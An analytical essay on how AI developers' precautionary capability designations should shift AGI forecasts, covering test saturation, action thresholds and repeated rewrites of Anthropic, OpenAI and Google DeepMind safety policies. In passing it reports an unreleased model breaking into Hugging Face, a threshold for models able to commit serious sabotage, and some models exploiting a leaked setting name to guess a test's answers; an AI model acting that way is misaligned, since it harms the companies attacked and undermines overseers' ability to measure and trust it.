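It is harder to get a baseline from experts for the Critical level, which concerns help with new biological threats. OpenAI introduced three tests in which models predict the results of unpublished experiments, and said that setting a threshold for each was difficult. It chose preliminary thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. So small a survey makes the thresholds imprecise, but this probably did not affect the result, because Astra clearly missed all three. It scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 on one test and 0.42 against 0.75 on another.

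OpenAI also retired an older test in which the model had to pick out the proteins that bind to a target. Each question offered five candidates, only one of them correct, but OpenAI did not tell the model how many to choose. Some interim versions inferred the number from the name of a software setting, which contained "single_true". With that information, a model could score about 20% by guessing, against a threshold of 30%, without using any biology. Astra scored zero, below the 7.6% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Treating either a high score or a fall to zero as a measure of biological skill could have misled a forecaster.

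### What saturation does to the false-alarm rate

Developers choose rule-out tests that almost any dangerous model would pass. Most weak models fail these tests, so the developer can clear them. As models improve, more of them pass while still below the danger threshold, so the tests clear fewer safe models even though they detect dangerous ones as well as before.

If a developer designates 95% of the models that have crossed the threshold and 10% of those that have not, a designation is 9.5 times as likely for a model that has crossed. If saturation raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 80%, the ratio falls to the 1.2 calculated earlier.

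The next table applies these illustrative rates to the earlier baseline example, with a 39.5% chance that the model has crossed the threshold and a 30% chance of the AGI milestone by the end of 2032.

| False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio for a crossing | Share of models designated | Chance that a designated model has crossed | AGI forecast after a designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 43.6% | 86.1% | 36.1% |
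| 40% | 2.4 | 61.7% | 60.8% | 32.8% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 85.9% | 43.7% | 30.5% |

Between the top and bottom rows, designations become almost twice as common although no model has become more capable, so the increase is not a sign of faster progress. Each designation also raises the AGI forecast by half a percentage point instead of six.

Designations have become common. By February 2026, Anthropic was applying ASL-3 protections to four of the five Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models it listed, all except the small Haiku 4.5. It later released Claude Sonnet 5.5 "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", the lower of its newer thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Some of these models may well have crossed their thresholds, since the models improved while the tests saturated, but the number of designations can't separate the effect of better models from that of saturated tests. Tests have also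 saturated outside biology. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that saturation left Anthropic relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate research.

### Whether saturation is itself a sign of progress

A "cannot rule out" designation caused by test saturation may still justify bringing an AGI forecast forward somewhat, because tests saturate as AI improves. Ho and Berg found that AI systems were mostly below expert level on public biology benchmarks in early 2023 and clearly above it on most of them by mid-2025. If such progress is faster in futures where AGI comes early, tests will saturate sooner in those futures, and false alarms will be more common there.

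The calculation can include the progress that made the tests too easy. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 90% if AGI is coming by the end of 2032 and 80% if it is not. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, the likelihood ratio for the milestone rises from 1.03 to 1.09, and a designation raises the forecast from 30% to 31.7% instead of 30.5%. The extra 1.2 points come from that progress.

A forecaster who follows published test scores has already counted most of that progress. Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the virology experts before Anthropic announced anything about Opus 4, and outsiders could see the public benchmarks saturate from one model to the next. When it released Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic also warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3. Someone who knew all this would learn little more from the designation, so most of the extra 1.2 points disappears.

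Most of the new evidence in May 2025 came from Anthropic's private tests, which showed higher uplift in the planning trial and better virology results, and raised concerns among the expert testers. Anthropic published these results with the model, so a forecaster could use them directly instead of the designation. Someone who had not followed AI since 2023 would have had good reason to make a larger revision, but the public scores alone would have justified most of it, even if Anthropic had never activated ASL-3.

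## How institutional caution lowers the bar

Two developers could get the same scores on the same tests and still make opposite decisions. Each developer uses the scores to estimate the probability that its model has crossed a capability threshold. It also chooses an action threshold, which is the probability at which it applies stronger safeguards. A cautious developer sets a low action threshold, so it designates more models that have not crossed the capability threshold.

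### Deriving the action threshold

Let p be the developer's probability that the model has crossed. If the developer applies strong safeguards to a model that has not crossed, it pays a needless cost, K. If it leaves a model that has crossed under weaker safeguards, the cost is L, the expected harm minus what the safeguards would have cost. The expected cost of acting needlessly is (1 − p) × K, and the expected cost of failing to act is p × L. Acting is the better choice when

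p × L > (1 − p) × K

which rearranges to p > K / (K + L). The action threshold is therefore

p* = K / (K + L)

If failing to take precautions when a model has crossed a capability threshold would be nine times as bad as taking them needlessly, the developer should take them once it puts the chance of a crossing at 10%. Outsiders who see the precautions learn only that the developer's estimate was 10% or more, so it could have been 12% or 90%.

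K includes inconvenience to honest users. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it set its biology monitors to catch as many dangerous conversations as possible, accepting false alarms as a result. On a deliberately difficult test set, about 35% of what the monitor flagged was acceptable biology. K also includes the computing power that safeguards use. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) puts the overhead of the company's newer monitoring at about 20%.

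L can be much larger. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If, for illustration, missing a crossing added a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $270 billion disaster, L would be $270 million. If needless safeguards cost $30 million, the action threshold would then be 10%. A company that ignored the public's losses and counted only its own would set a higher threshold.

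The next table shows how much the choice matters to a forecaster. Its inputs are all illustrative, and it assumes that 1,000 models take the same tests and that the developer's probabilities are accurate. The developer gives 300 models a 5% chance of having crossed the threshold, 200 a 20% chance, 200 a 50% chance and 300 an 80% chance. In total, 395 have crossed it, which matches the 39.5% in the baseline example. The AGI forecast again starts at 30%.

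| Action threshold | L as a multiple of K | Models designated | Designated models that crossed | AGI forecast after a designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1,000 | 39.5% | 30.0% |
| 10% | 9 | 700 | 54.3% | 31.9% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 500 | 68.0% | 33.8% |
| 70% | 0.43 | 300 | 80.0% | 35.3% |

If the developer designates any model with at least a 1% chance of having crossed the capability threshold, every model qualifies and its announcements carry no information. If the minimum is 10%, a designated model has a 54.3% chance of having crossed. Most designated models have a chance well above 10%, so readers should not take "at least 10%" to mean "about 10%".

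### ChatGPT agent and o3

ChatGPT agent, which browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks for its user, was OpenAI's first product rated High in biology and chemistry. Three months earlier, OpenAI had released o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company's Safety Advisory Group had decided that o3 did not reach High in any category. The same version of the Preparedness Framework governed both decisions, so new rules can't explain the difference.

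Test results don't explain much of it either. The table combines OpenAI's system cards for o3 and the agent.

| Test | o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on five stages of making a biological weapon | Above 20% at each stage | Above 20% at each stage |
| Virology troubleshooting | Above the human average | Above the human average, no better than earlier models |
| Errors in published protocols | Below the median expert's 42% after a correction | Highest of the models, but below 42% |
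| Tacit laboratory knowledge | Between expert baselines of 63% and 80% | Between the same baselines |
| Ten biology questions needing long literature searches | 1.5 correct on average | 4 correct |
| Attack on a simulated retailer's network | Succeeded only when given part of the solution | Same |
| Reproducing AI research papers | Similar | Similar |

In April, OpenAI reported a score of 43% for a version of o3 on the published-protocols test. It later lowered that score after further work to remove contamination. The agent's score in July was thus lower than the 43% OpenAI had for o3 when it decided that o3 was not High.

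The clearest gain was in searching the literature. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that the agent performed at roughly o3's level except on tasks that required it to find and combine many sources. SecureBio thought this ability would be useful to a malicious actor. But it had picked the ten questions in the table because they depended on searching and o3 usually got them wrong, which favoured the agent. The agent also failed on 15 hard virology questions that o3 usually got wrong.

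OpenAI also ran a trial with people who had technical training outside biology. They took written quizzes on two biological agents, with and without ChatGPT agent. The average score on one quiz was 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with it and 37.8% without. The participants used a version of the product with safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about what the model could do without them.

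### What changed between April and July

OpenAI explained that its earlier models were "already on the cusp" of High, and that recent gains, though each might look minor, could together take a model over the threshold. This is a sensible way to treat gradual progress, because otherwise a developer could keep excusing each new model as barely better than the last.

The designation could also reflect a very small change in OpenAI's risk estimate. Suppose OpenAI applied it whenever it saw at least a 10% chance that a model had crossed the capability threshold, and put that chance at 8% for o3 and 12% for the agent. The agent would receive the designation and o3 would not, but a forecaster who knew both figures would raise the AGI forecast by only about half a percentage point.

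Another possibility is that OpenAI lowered its threshold for acting. In April it had written that several biology tests put its models on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices, and that it expected them to reach that capability soon. If OpenAI had required strong safeguards whenever it could not rule out that capability, o3 might well have qualified. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the July decision on similar grounds. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as being unable to "say for sure" that the agent could enable a novice, but believing that a release without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The headline omits his doubt. His argument is about the harm that could result from being wrong, and it would apply to any model with a more than trivial chance of having reached that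 capability.

Outsiders cannot fully separate these explanations. The agent's search ability was new, and OpenAI may have had unpublished reasons for concern. But most scores were flat, so the designation is better evidence of how OpenAI was weighing possible mistakes than of a jump in AI capability. Moving a timeline forecast by more than a percentage point would be hard to justify from the announcement alone.

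### When the safeguards are ready

K depends on how many of the required safeguards the developer has already built. Before it has built them, a designation means paying for them and probably delaying a product. Once they are running on other models, the developer can extend them to one more model cheaply. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards and to need few new ones for most releases.

Suppose L is 9 units throughout. If designating a model would delay its release, causing a loss of 6 units, the action threshold is 6 / 15, or 40%. Once the developer finishes the safeguards and that loss falls to 1 unit, the threshold is 10%. The developer would therefore designate a model with a 20% chance of having crossed the capability threshold only after finishing the safeguards, even though neither the model nor anyone's opinion of it had changed.

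OpenAI's biology safeguards were well advanced by the time it launched the agent in July, so it could treat a model as High without starting from nothing. It had put "significant mitigations" on o3 in April, although its rules did not require them. In June, OpenAI said it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. It also said that early versions of its full protection plan were running on many current models, including o3, and that this experience had helped it improve the technical systems and fix problems in human review. Anthropic had a similar motive when it chose to practise ASL-3 on Claude Opus 4.

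The timing is consistent with the designation being made because safeguards were ready, but doesn't prove it. OpenAI starts building safeguards when it expects a model to cross a capability threshold, so the same expectation of progress could have led to both the safeguards and the designation.

A developer that isn't ready for a designation may delay it, especially if the evidence is ambiguous and a launch date is near. If the developer announces one anyway and accepts a later launch, the announcement is stronger evidence, because a higher K implies a higher action threshold. OpenAI did this with Astra in August 2026, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the protections. A forecaster should therefore find out what a developer gave up to make a precautionary designation before reading much into it.

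### The precautionary High rating in cybersecurity

OpenAI became more cautious about hacking before it designated any model "High" for that risk. In December 2025, it announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'". It cited rising scores in capture-the-flag contests, in which a model must break into a test system to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, scored 76% in November.

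Even while planning for models to reach High in cybersecurity, OpenAI did not assign the rating automatically. It placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High while predicting that a model would cross the threshold "in the near future", and it repeated both the finding and the prediction for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the decision unusually clearly. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose a test for each skill and set a "canary threshold" for each. Passing all three tests was necessary for High but not sufficient, because the tests left out features of real attacks such as active defenders. GPT-5.3-Codex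 was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High, though it was not certain that the model had the capability.

In this case some of the measured abilities had clearly improved:

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag contests | Level | Level |
| CVE-Bench, on flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, on complete attacks in simulated networks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

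In one Cyber Range scenario, the model had to recognise that a server was running an altered program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and use a flaw in it to take control. Earlier models had done this only when testers supplied the necessary memory addresses, but GPT-5.3-Codex did it without them. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that the success rate on simulated network attacks rose from 68% to 86%. It found little change in vulnerability research or in evading detection, and the model solved none of the challenges in Irregular's benchmark of longer, more realistic operations.

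The rating changed more abruptly than the ability did. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which it measured with CVE-Bench. Each model made three attempts at 34 challenges, so the difference between 87% and 90% is about three attempts out of 102. If that test decided the rating, a few lucky or unlucky runs could have given a different model the first High rating.

The rating also had limited relevance to AGI. On tests of AI research and engineering, which are closer to AGI, GPT-5.3-Codex performed about as well as its predecessor or slightly worse, and OpenAI ruled out High for AI self-improvement. A forecaster who heard only the announcement would have missed this. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "our first model that hits 'high'", which also left out the company's uncertainty.

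### Whether caution is itself evidence of progress

One objection to discounting cautious decisions is that developers become cautious because their models are becoming dangerous, so their caution is evidence of capability. OpenAI's record in cybersecurity supports this. Its models' scores rose sharply, it began planning for High, and it gave a model that designation only after the model passed tests that earlier ones had failed.

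Suppose the forecaster in the earlier calculation does not know whether the developer's action threshold is 10% or 40%, and considers the two equally likely whether or not AGI is coming by the end of 2032. A designation then raises the AGI forecast from 30% to 32.7%. Now suppose rapid progress inside the company tends to make it more cautious, so that the chance of the 10% threshold is 60% if AGI is coming by then and 40% if it is not. The forecast then rises to 34.1%, so in this illustration the link between progress and caution adds 1.4 percentage points.

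That figure is for someone who sees only the designation. For a reader who has already updated on the published Cyber Range results, the company's caution is further evidence only insofar as it reflects unpublished information. A company can also become more cautious for reasons unrelated to AGI, such as finished safeguards, new leadership, legal advice or commercial motives. The objection therefore justifies updating somewhat on a cautious decision, but mostly when the published tests are uninformative and the company has shown that its caution follows its private results.

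### Steady and changing caution

A forecaster can allow for a steady level of caution, even an extreme one, as OpenAI's biology ratings after July 2025 show. In August, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in almost the same words it had used for the agent, again without "definitive evidence". Later models received the rating too, including GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, which scored about the same as its predecessor on most of the biology tests. If OpenAI was going to give nearly every new leading model this rating, each repetition had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

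Changes in a developer's caution are harder to handle because they can look like progress. In the illustrative group of 1,000 models, a developer that lowers its action threshold from 40% to 10% designates 700 models instead of 500, although none of them has improved. A forecaster who still assumes the old threshold would raise the AGI forecast by 3.8 percentage points after a designation, instead of the correct 1.9.

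Comparing the newly designated model with the last one the developer left below the tier can reveal whether the developer has lowered its threshold for acting. If the two models score about the same on the same tests, as ChatGPT agent and o3 did, a lower threshold is a serious possibility and the timeline forecast should change little. If the new model does something its predecessor could not, as GPT-5.3-Codex did in several simulated attacks, more of the designation is likely to reflect capability. The comparison works best when the developer has run both models on identical tests. OpenAI changed its capture-the-flag challenges between o3 and ChatGPT agent, so it had to rerun o3 to get comparable scores.

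## What happens when the rules are rewritten

Comparing a newly designated model with the last one left below the tier works only if the developer judged both by the same capability threshold and decision rule. Developers have rarely kept either fixed. Within fourteen months of releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic issued five new versions of its safety policy. Google DeepMind issued two of its own in the same period, and OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026.

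Suppose a model can halve the time that a team of trained biologists spends on reading, planning and troubleshooting, but cannot supply the judgement of a world-leading weapons specialist. On 25 May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons was the ability to "significantly help threat actors", such as expert-backed teams. Halving that time is significant help, so the model would have crossed the threshold. New wording took effect on 26 May, under which a model had to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such weapons require. The same model would no longer have crossed. A list of designations would record this as a change in the model's status, even though its abilities were the same on both days.

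A new decision rule can make later designations incomparable with earlier ones, even if the threshold stays the same. A developer that must prove a model is safe will designate more models than one that only has to say whether it believes the model is safe.

### Anthropic's rules before Claude Opus 4

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), AI Safety Levels described both models and safeguards in the first version, of September 2023, and Anthropic assessed models with tests it had specified in advance. In October 2024, Anthropic limited the term to safeguards and replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, explaining that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too conservative. The precautionary designation of Opus 4 followed from that change, because Anthropic now had to act whenever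 the argument failed. Under the 2023 rules, Anthropic would have assessed the same model with the fixed tests, and nobody can say for certain what the result would have been.

The October 2024 revision also turned one threshold into a checkpoint that would only prompt more testing. Previously, a model able to replicate and adapt on its own had required stronger safeguards. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first described, did not need ASL-3 safeguards.

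In March 2025, shortly before launching Opus 4, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it reached the one below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day of the launch, pointed out that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the detailed "warning sign evaluations" in the original promise were still missing. Anthropic had disclosed the change in its changelog, so "quietly" is a little unfair, but the missing tests matter to a forecaster because they left outsiders with no preset bar for checking Anthropic's decision to rule out ASL-4 for Opus 4.

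The other change took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before the launch. Anthropic no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a hostile state. It argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft.

A critic could reasonably say that the developer lowered its safeguard standard just in time to meet it. The capability threshold did not change, but when the safeguards are less demanding, a developer needs less evidence that a model has reached the threshold before applying them. If the change affected the Opus 4 decision at all, it made the designation easier to issue and therefore slightly weaker as evidence of capability.

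### The thresholds of 2026

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised two of the new thresholds within five months. The table compares the new wording with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when Opus 4 came out.

| In force from | Novel weapons | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 (2.2) | "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states | "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
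| February 2026 (3.0) | "significantly help threat actors" | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| April 2026 (3.1) | No change | Doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| May 2026 (3.3) | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | No change |
| July 2026 (3.4) | No change | No crossing if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes |

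The revisions widened the weapons wording in some ways and narrowed it in others. In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the table of thresholds. For known chemical and biological weapons, it added a condition that they have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". It also widened the threshold covering state programmes to include threat actors in general. The May revision then narrowed that threshold by requiring a substitute for rare experts, but also lowered the damage that counts from "far beyond" COVID-19 to comparable with it.

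The research threshold is harder to follow. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably achieve much less, because they also need computing power. Anyone who had read the February wording as referring to productivity would have expected the threshold to be crossed much earlier.

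The July revision also settled whether AI crosses the threshold if it only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI tools, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, since two threefold years make a ninefold gain, but the yearly gain has not increased. Anthropic now says this would not be a crossing, because the trend might continue without accelerating. That is a defensible way to define runaway self-improvement, but a forecaster would also want to know that AI was responsible for half the progress, and could not learn this from a result of "not crossed".

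A model can also speed up the trend without crossing the threshold. The LessWrong analysis *AI hallucinating misleading information* notes that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows capabilities growing faster than linearly, but not at the doubled rate in the threshold's definition.

One of the changes brought more models over a threshold. Two weeks after finding that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, Anthropic replaced that threshold with one for models that have enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the replacement as similar in spirit and says it would probably include several past models. Opus 4.6, the most capable of them, is presumably one, so it would have gone from "not crossed" to "crossed" within two weeks without further training.

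### Claude Mythos Preview and the missing ASL-4

Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card in April 2026. It was the company's first card under the rewritten policy, which no longer uses "AI Safety Levels" to name capability thresholds. The card puts less emphasis on whether a test rules a capability in or out. Anthropic must still say whether it believes a model has crossed each threshold, but the policy has no equivalent of the old rule that treated doubtful cases as crossings.

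The card's finding on known weapons would have been a typical precautionary designation a year earlier. Anthropic writes that it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes this threshold, now called CB-1. Mythos Preview could give specific, usable information and might save even experts substantial time. Anthropic applied protections that it considered at least as strong as ASL-3, but it announced no new level because the stronger safeguards were already standard for models of this kind. It also says that when safeguards are sufficient, it may analyse whether a model has crossed a threshold in less detail, since the answer matters less to the overall risk. This leaves forecasters with less information about models that are near or above a threshold.

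Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, which covers novel weapons. Biologists with PhDs used the model to construct catastrophic scenarios, and all their plans had critical shortcomings, whereas experts consistently produced largely feasible ones. The model nearly matched leading specialists at designing biological sequences, but expert testers found it poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. Anthropic then conceded that on "a very literal reading" of the threshold, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help, in the sense that they made the relevant people more productive. It said it would probably revise the wording, and did so seven weeks later.

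Anthropic has never activated ASL-4, but the lack of an activation since February 2026 is almost no evidence of slow progress, because no threshold now triggers a level with that name. It would have been stronger evidence under the old policy. Suppose, as an illustration, that Anthropic would have activated ASL-4 by the end of 2026 with a probability of 60% if the AGI milestone is coming by the end of 2032, and 40% if it is not. The lack of an activation would then have had a likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67, and would have lowered a 30% forecast to 22.2%. Under the new policy, Anthropic could still use the name for a future set of safeguards, but the absence is almost equally certain in both cases, so the ratio is close to 1 and the forecast should stay at about 30%.

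A forecaster who tracked only the levels would have recorded nothing, but the card contained other evidence. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, mainly because of its hacking skills, and noted that the policy had not required this. It also judged, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the automated-research threshold.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

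Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, a model would have been rated Critical for persuasion if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief they would normally resist. In April 2025, the month it released o3, OpenAI published a second version that no longer tracked persuasion, arguing that such risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called this argument "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI no longer rates models for persuasion, so the lack of a rating is as uninformative as the lack of an ASL-4 activation.

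The cybersecurity thresholds have been more stable. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman complained that the High level was vague and depended on "automating" attacks, when a model might greatly help human hackers without automating anything. He thought the Critical level sounded "extremely high". OpenAI used this same version for the first High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex, the decision to keep GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, and the announcement on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached Critical. These three ratings form a better series than anything in Anthropic's record over the same months, although OpenAI's tests and its caution could have changed.

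That series may end soon, because OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. According to Constantin, the company said that the document, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two recent developments, the preliminary evidence about Astra and an incident in which an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, organises safeguards by stage, from research to release, rather than by risk tier. Once the new framework is out, a forecaster should check the wording of its first designations and of earlier ones before comparing them.

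Google DeepMind's April 2026 update is a milder case because it added levels below the existing ones. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the new Tracked Capability Level for weapons is almost the same as the critical level, but refers to "significant" instead of "severe" harm. The company does not explain the difference. The first Google model to reach the tracked level might therefore be no more capable than a model that received no label in March 2026. Old and new findings about critical levels remain roughly comparable as long as nobody counts tracked-level findings among them.

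The same update raised the security standard for critical levels that involve misuse, partly to protect against insiders. This is roughly the reverse of Anthropic's change in May 2025. Finding that a model has reached such a level now costs the company more, which could raise its action threshold.

### Better threat models or a moved bar

Developers can have good reasons to rewrite a threshold, because they learn about a threat by testing for it and some early thresholds were badly drafted. They also have a motive to move a threshold when a model is about to cross it and the required safeguards are expensive, and both can apply to the same rewrite.

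Anthropic's explanation of the February 2026 rewrite supports both readings. Measurement was one problem, since preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than Anthropic expected. But by the company's own account, the approach of stronger models was also a reason for the change. It said that the higher levels might be impossible for one company to meet alone, and that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". It considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance would be easy, and rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. It moved the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry instead. In 2025 it had expected the novel-weapons threshold to require ASL-4, but its own plan since February has been to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses and to share recommendations with policymakers.

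The May revision looks more like a correction. Read literally, the February wording already covered many existing models, so it could not have separated dangerous models from ordinary ones. Anthropic was testing Mythos Preview against the standard of a top research team in April, before it changed the text, and had used similar language in an earlier policy. It also had less to gain from staying below the threshold, because it had dropped the burdensome obligations in February.

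The order of events still gives some reason for suspicion. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below the reworded threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to what the February wording had described. That assessment is better evidence of the model's capability than the judgment that it was below the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August report, Mowshowitz complains more broadly that at several points the company concedes versions of his objections and then leaves its conclusions unchanged.

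The best way to tell the two readings apart would be to judge the same models under both versions of the rule, much as a statistics office publishes old and new unemployment figures side by side when it changes the definition. If the new wording clears only the model about to launch, the developer probably loosened the standard. If it also reclassifies older models, including some into a higher risk category, the change is more likely to reflect a better threat model. Anthropic has provided some of this evidence, such as its remark that the sabotage threshold would include past models. Outside reviewers with access to non-public material could add more by applying the old wording to new models. METR had such access when it reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, and it decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk.

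A rewrite is a sign of progress if developers are more likely to make one when their models are close to a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that models are close in 50% of futures where the milestone arrives by the end of 2032 and in 35% of the others, and that a developer rewrites its thresholds half the time when models are close and a quarter of the time when they are not. The likelihood ratio of a rewrite is then 0.375 / 0.3375, or 1.11, which raises a 30% forecast to 32.3%, nearly as much as the baseline designation does.

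This applies best to an unexpected rewrite that the developer says was prompted by its models. Another small revision by Anthropic would meet neither condition, after five versions in under five months. OpenAI's August announcement comes closer because the company cited what its models had just done, but it was not entirely unexpected, since OpenAI's doubts about Astra had been public for eleven days.

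## What competition and publicity add

A designation can make or lose a company money, regardless of what its tests show or its rules require. Sceptics think it mostly makes money, because a danger rating works as an advertisement. If they are right, companies will designate many models that have not crossed a threshold, and a designation should barely change a forecast.

### The advertising argument

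The argument needs four premises:

1. Calling a model dangerous implies that it is powerful.
2. The warning attracts attention that the company would otherwise have to buy.
3. The attention brings in customers or investors.
4. The warning costs the company little.

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, applies this reasoning to warnings of human extinction in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He writes that if AI could end civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He thinks a sincere warning can still sell, "intentional or not", and does not accuse anyone of lying. He also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock market listings.

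Quanta Magazine (2026) extends the argument to system cards, the documents in which companies usually announce designations. It calls a frightening card "the best advertising money can't buy" and notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 card omitted human prompts and interventions from an alarming story about the model. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus sees a routine of "scare, hype, release" that began in 2019, when OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Some people behind that announcement later founded Anthropic.

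Companies and the press treat danger as a sign of power. Sam Altman, for instance, presented OpenAI's doubtful first High rating in cybersecurity as a milestone. Danger also attracts attention, as the headlines about ChatGPT agent and Astra show.

It is much less clear that the attention helps sell anything. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, so companies seem to prefer advertising a helpful product to advertising a frightening one. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, reports that airlines found it worse to voice a fear about themselves than to say nothing. The comparison is imperfect, since passengers don't want a more powerful airline, and investors may like a warning that puts off the public. A designation's effect is also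 hard to isolate in sales figures, because it usually comes with a new and better model.

The pattern Marcus describes, in which a company warns about a model and later releases it, also has an innocent explanation. The company may be holding the model back until its safeguards are ready. GPT-2 looks like a false alarm in hindsight, but OpenAI issued that warning years before it had risk tiers.

### The replies

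Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the charge of a "marketing-based stunt" in a Bloomberg interview, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). He said he always discusses solutions and that short clips on social media leave them out. He was defending his predictions about job losses, so his reply has little bearing on safety designations.

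In August, Ma (2026) reports, Amodei also denied that he was responsible for the public's sense of doom about AI. Willison (2026) quotes the post, in which Amodei blames a long-standing distrust of companies and governments and rejects the "glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin" that some people had urged Anthropic to run. That advice suggests that some observers thought the warnings were bad for business. But if Amodei is right that the warnings did not cause the public's hostility, they also hurt the company less than its defenders suppose.

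Alexander (2026) offers better evidence of sincerity in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Others gave up money to speak out, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked $2 million in equity by leaving OpenAI without signing a non-disparagement agreement.

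This is convincing evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but a sincere company can still raise false alarms. If Anthropic's leaders were already worried in 2013, their worry did not depend on what Claude could do in 2025. A forecaster who accepts Alexander's case should expect Anthropic to act at a low threshold, which also makes a designation weaker evidence.

### What a designation costs

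The Astra designation helped slow OpenAI's own research. The company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in as well as to Astra's preliminary results, so the designation accounts for only part of it.

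Rivals may not slow down at the same time. A week after the Astra announcement, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. An analyst who goes by ChrisGPT told Axios that this would probably let Anthropic reach AGI first. That is one person's guess, but a company in a close race has to consider it.

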